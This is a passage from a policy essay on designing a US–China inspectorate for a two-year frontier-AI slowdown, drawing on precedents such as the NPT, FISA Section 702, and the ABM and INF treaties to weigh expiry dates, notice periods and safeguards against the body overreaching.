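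An outside court can overrule a body that exceeds its powers, if the court learns what the body is doing and is willing to stop it. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has a mixed record. WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reports that in March 2026 the court objected to search filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals or records, but approved another year of surveillance anyway. The FBI says over 99% of its searches follow the rules. Critics in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reply that nobody logged the filtered searches as searches, so audits missed them. A court for an AI agreement should therefore see the original records and hear from both rivals, since each has a motive to point out what the other omits.

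Requiring unanimity for every change to the mandate makes a power as hard to remove as to add. The remedy is to require every member's consent to add a power but far fewer members' consent to remove one. Even this wouldn't limit the body if all its member governments wanted it to have more power, as the European Community's did in the 1970s.

A coordination body's powers are hardest to limit in emergencies. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the technical body could immediately change computing thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days, unless the council objected. This is fast enough to respond to a sudden discovery, but it treats the council's silence as consent. A safer rule would let only urgent changes take effect at once and end them after 30 days unless members confirmed them.

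### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces members to reconsider a power without anyone having to organise its repeal. How seriously they reconsider it depends on what happens if they can't agree.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and called for a conference after 25 years to decide whether it should continue indefinitely or "be extended for an additional fixed period or periods" (quoted in Kimball and Rydell, 2020, *The NPT in 1995*). Members could not choose to end it. The decision required only a simple majority, and by the conference's third week Canada had signed up at least 90 states, more than half, for indefinite extension, according to the Acronym Institute.

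A group led by Indonesia proposed the main alternative, which was to renew the treaty for 25 years at a time. Jayantha Dhanapala, the conference's president, recalls in UNIDIR's *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2005) that proposals for fixed periods had no political or regional bloc behind them, while supporters of a permanent treaty campaigned intensively in almost every country. He avoided a divisive vote by getting members to agree that a majority existed for a permanent treaty. In return, states without nuclear weapons got a stronger review process, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution on the Middle East.

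Only the NPT's extension was legally binding. The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document, as Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) reports. Under Indonesia's plan, the nuclear powers would have faced another renewal in 2020. Permanence was probably right for a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, because it let states plan on their neighbours not acquiring them. But the states that wanted disarmament gave up their best bargaining tool in exchange for promises they couldn't enforce.

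US surveillance law has had many more renewals. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, and the agencies also pick up messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and did not miss a renewal deadline for nearly two decades, according to Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. The government says over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, as KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports. Lawmakers who let it lapse could be blamed for an attack, while few voters would ever hear about a misused search.

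Section 702's renewal deadlines gave critics some leverage, and they won reforms in 2024. In April 2026 a five-year renewal failed and Congress extended the law by ten days. The House then voted 235 to 191 for a bill that would have renewed the law until 2029 and banned a central bank digital currency, but the Senate refused to take it up (Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). In June the House rejected a temporary extension by 218 votes to 198. By then the main obstacle was Democrats' distrust of President Trump's choice for acting intelligence director, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026).

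Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but surveillance continued because the law allows collection until the court's yearly approval expires in March 2027. The director of national intelligence told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. According to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, supporters by then wanted to put the renewal into the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably reform the programme, took office. A member who wanted to require warrants would then have to vote against the whole defence bill.

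Renewal was easy in both cases because a simple majority could approve it and the alternative was either frightening or not offered. A clause that ends a power unless a supermajority renews it makes renewal harder. The table shows how likely a power is to survive in a ten-member body where each member independently has the same chance of supporting renewal.

| Votes needed to renew | Each member 60% likely to support it | Each member 90% likely to support it |
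|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 63% | 99.8% |
| 7 of 10 | 38% | 99% |
| 8 of 10 | 17% | 93% |

Requiring eight votes to renew a power usually ends it if it is disputed, but rarely if it is popular. The House's 235 votes were about 55% of those cast, so they would not have met a two-thirds requirement. But an eight-vote rule also lets any three members demand a favour for their support, as Democrats did over the intelligence appointment. The clause also has to end the power in practice, which it doesn't do if a separate approval keeps the power going for nine months.

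Expiry has a further cost in a slowdown, because developers can prepare for the end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that they would use the last months to get ready for a new push, and that a renewal vote would attract lobbying. The running example (3 a month for pacing, 5 for cheating unnoticed, 1 for racing, δ = 0.9) shows how serious this is. Near the end, a cheat has little left to lose except the renewal. Suppose a renewed agreement would last for good, and discovery would prevent renewal. If q is the chance of renewal and L the detection lag in months, cheating in the last L months doesn't pay when

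**q ≥ (1 − δ^L)/δ^L.**

If inspectors take one month to catch a cheat, an 11% chance of renewal is enough for the agreement to hold. The chance has to be 37% if they take three months, and 88% if they take six. An expiry date is therefore fairly safe when inspectors are quick, but it could ruin an agreement when they need half a year.

Finke proposes a pause of fixed length, with an organisation created at its start to specify when development could safely resume. The organisation could use what researchers learn during the pause, but it would also influence how long its own work lasted. The members should therefore keep the final decision.

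### The right to leave

A right to leave at short notice limits a coordination body's power, because members can quit as soon as it overreaches. It also lets a developer leave just after a breakthrough, when it has the most to gain from doing so. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended the withdrawal a day before the three-month notice period ended, and claimed in 2003 that it needed to wait only one more day.

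The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building national missile defences, and required six months' notice from a party that wanted to leave. The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002. The Pentagon was clearing trees at Fort Greely in Alaska before the United States gave notice, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Alaska Test Bed Fallacy*. In April, Boeing awarded a silo contract worth about $60 million, and officials broke ground two days after the treaty ended. The preparations were hard to challenge because the site would have been legal if the United States had built it strictly for testing.

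Russia responded mildly. Its defence minister called the American defences "virtual" (Boese, 2002, *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*). The first silos were not due until September 2004, so Russia had the six months' notice and more than two years after the withdrawal to decide what to do.

The INF Treaty on ground-launched missiles also required six months' notice of withdrawal. The United States gave notice in February 2019, left on 2 August and tested a missile of the banned type on 18 August. Pentagon officials had announced in March that they would hold such a test, according to DW's *US tests first cruise missile after treaty pullout*. The notice period warned others, but the American missile was almost ready by the time it ended.

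For AI developers, how much notice is useful depends on how fast the others can restart. If they need two months, as in the earlier example, a developer that leaves without notice gains a two-month head start. That could reverse the order of the leading US companies, and it would close more than a quarter of the seven-month gap that Finke assumes between American and Chinese models. Two months' notice removes this advantage, but only if the departing developer keeps to the limits until the last day and installs no new chips during the notice period.

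A very long notice period for withdrawal is risky because a member may need to respond to a country that never joined. Finke recommends about four months, the fastest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far, so that members can stay ahead of an outsider who starts building. This gives a range of two to four months' notice for a slowdown between rivals. Scher and colleagues require 12 months, which makes sense if any new race would be fatal but weakens the right to leave much more.

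A notice period restrains only developers that give notice before leaving. A developer that wants to race could instead break the agreement immediately and keep its head start until the others found out. A developer that leaves after giving notice should therefore get its deposit back, and one that cheats should lose it.

### An inspectorate for a two-year slowdown

Suppose the United States and China agree to slow their leading developers for two years and set up a joint inspectorate. Its founding rules could be as follows.

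- Mandate: inspectors count chips, visit data centres, question staff and read developers' records to check agreed limits on training and capabilities research. They report to both governments and have no other powers. A separate panel, with three members from each country and three whom both accept, decides within 30 days whether a breach occurred. Each government then chooses its own response.
- Staffing: each country nominates half of about 120 inspectors, and the other can reject nominees. Inspectors serve for two years and can't work for a developer they inspected for two years afterwards.
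- Budget: each country pays half of about $100 million a year. Both must approve the second year's money, and a reserve covers four months of inspections if they don't.
- Expiry: the agreement ends after 24 months unless both governments renew it in month 20, for at most one year at a time. Either can leave on four months' notice, and the limits and inspections apply until the last day.
- Amendment: both countries must ratify any new power, at least 60 days after publishing the text. Either can remove a power on four months' notice, but the other can treat that as notice to leave. Emergency changes to thresholds lapse after 30 days unless both confirm them.

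The staff of 120 would include 72 inspectors based at developers, with six at each of 12 companies, the same number that METR has at Anthropic. The 44 visits a quarter in the earlier example would occupy another 17 people if each visit took five inspectors one week. That leaves about 30 people to analyse records. At $500,000 each, including overheads, the staff would cost $60 million, and the rest of the budget would cover travel, equipment and the panel.

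The first pressure to expand the inspectors' role would probably come within weeks, when companies asked them in advance whether a particular experiment was allowed or counted as capabilities research. If inspectors answered, cautious companies would soon wait for an answer before starting anything, and the inspectorate would become a licensing office without any change to its mandate. Only the panel should interpret the limits, in general rulings that it gives to both sides. This would leave companies less certain and produce more disputes, but inspectors would not decide which experiments could go ahead.

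A serious incident would test the mandate next. If AI agents attacked a hospital, both governments might want the inspectors, who already had access, to shut the model down. The governments should use their own domestic powers instead, because those remain subject to national law. Month 20 would also be difficult, because a company that thought renewal unlikely could start preparing for the race while the limits still applied.

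### When a crisis comes

Frightened governments can ignore all of these rules, however the treaty is worded. They can call a new power temporary, reinterpret the list or agree in private not to enforce it.

A coordination body's rules are harder for it to ignore when it can't act without others' help. Supporters of renewing section 702 worry that phone and internet companies will refuse to cooperate once the court's approval runs out. Companies currently risk fines of $250,000 a day if they refuse. The expiry date has some force because the companies control the data, so an agency that wanted to continue without legal authority would still need their help.

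The inspectorate's founders could use the same principle. Developers would keep their chips, and inspectors would have no switch to turn them off. Records would stay on the developers' premises, where inspectors could read them but not copy them into a central archive. Any deposits would stay in banks outside the inspectorate's control. Inspectors who exceeded their mandate would then be unable to shut down chips, search a central archive or seize money. If the parties later added an off-switch, using it should require several independent signatures, and the inspectorate should hold none of the keys.

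This arrangement limits the inspectorate much better than it limits the two governments. Either government could still send police into a data centre on its own territory or order a local bank to freeze a deposit, but it would have to do so openly, and the other could respond. If both wanted to strengthen the inspectorate, they would need time to collect the chips, data and money, which would give companies, courts and other countries a chance to object.
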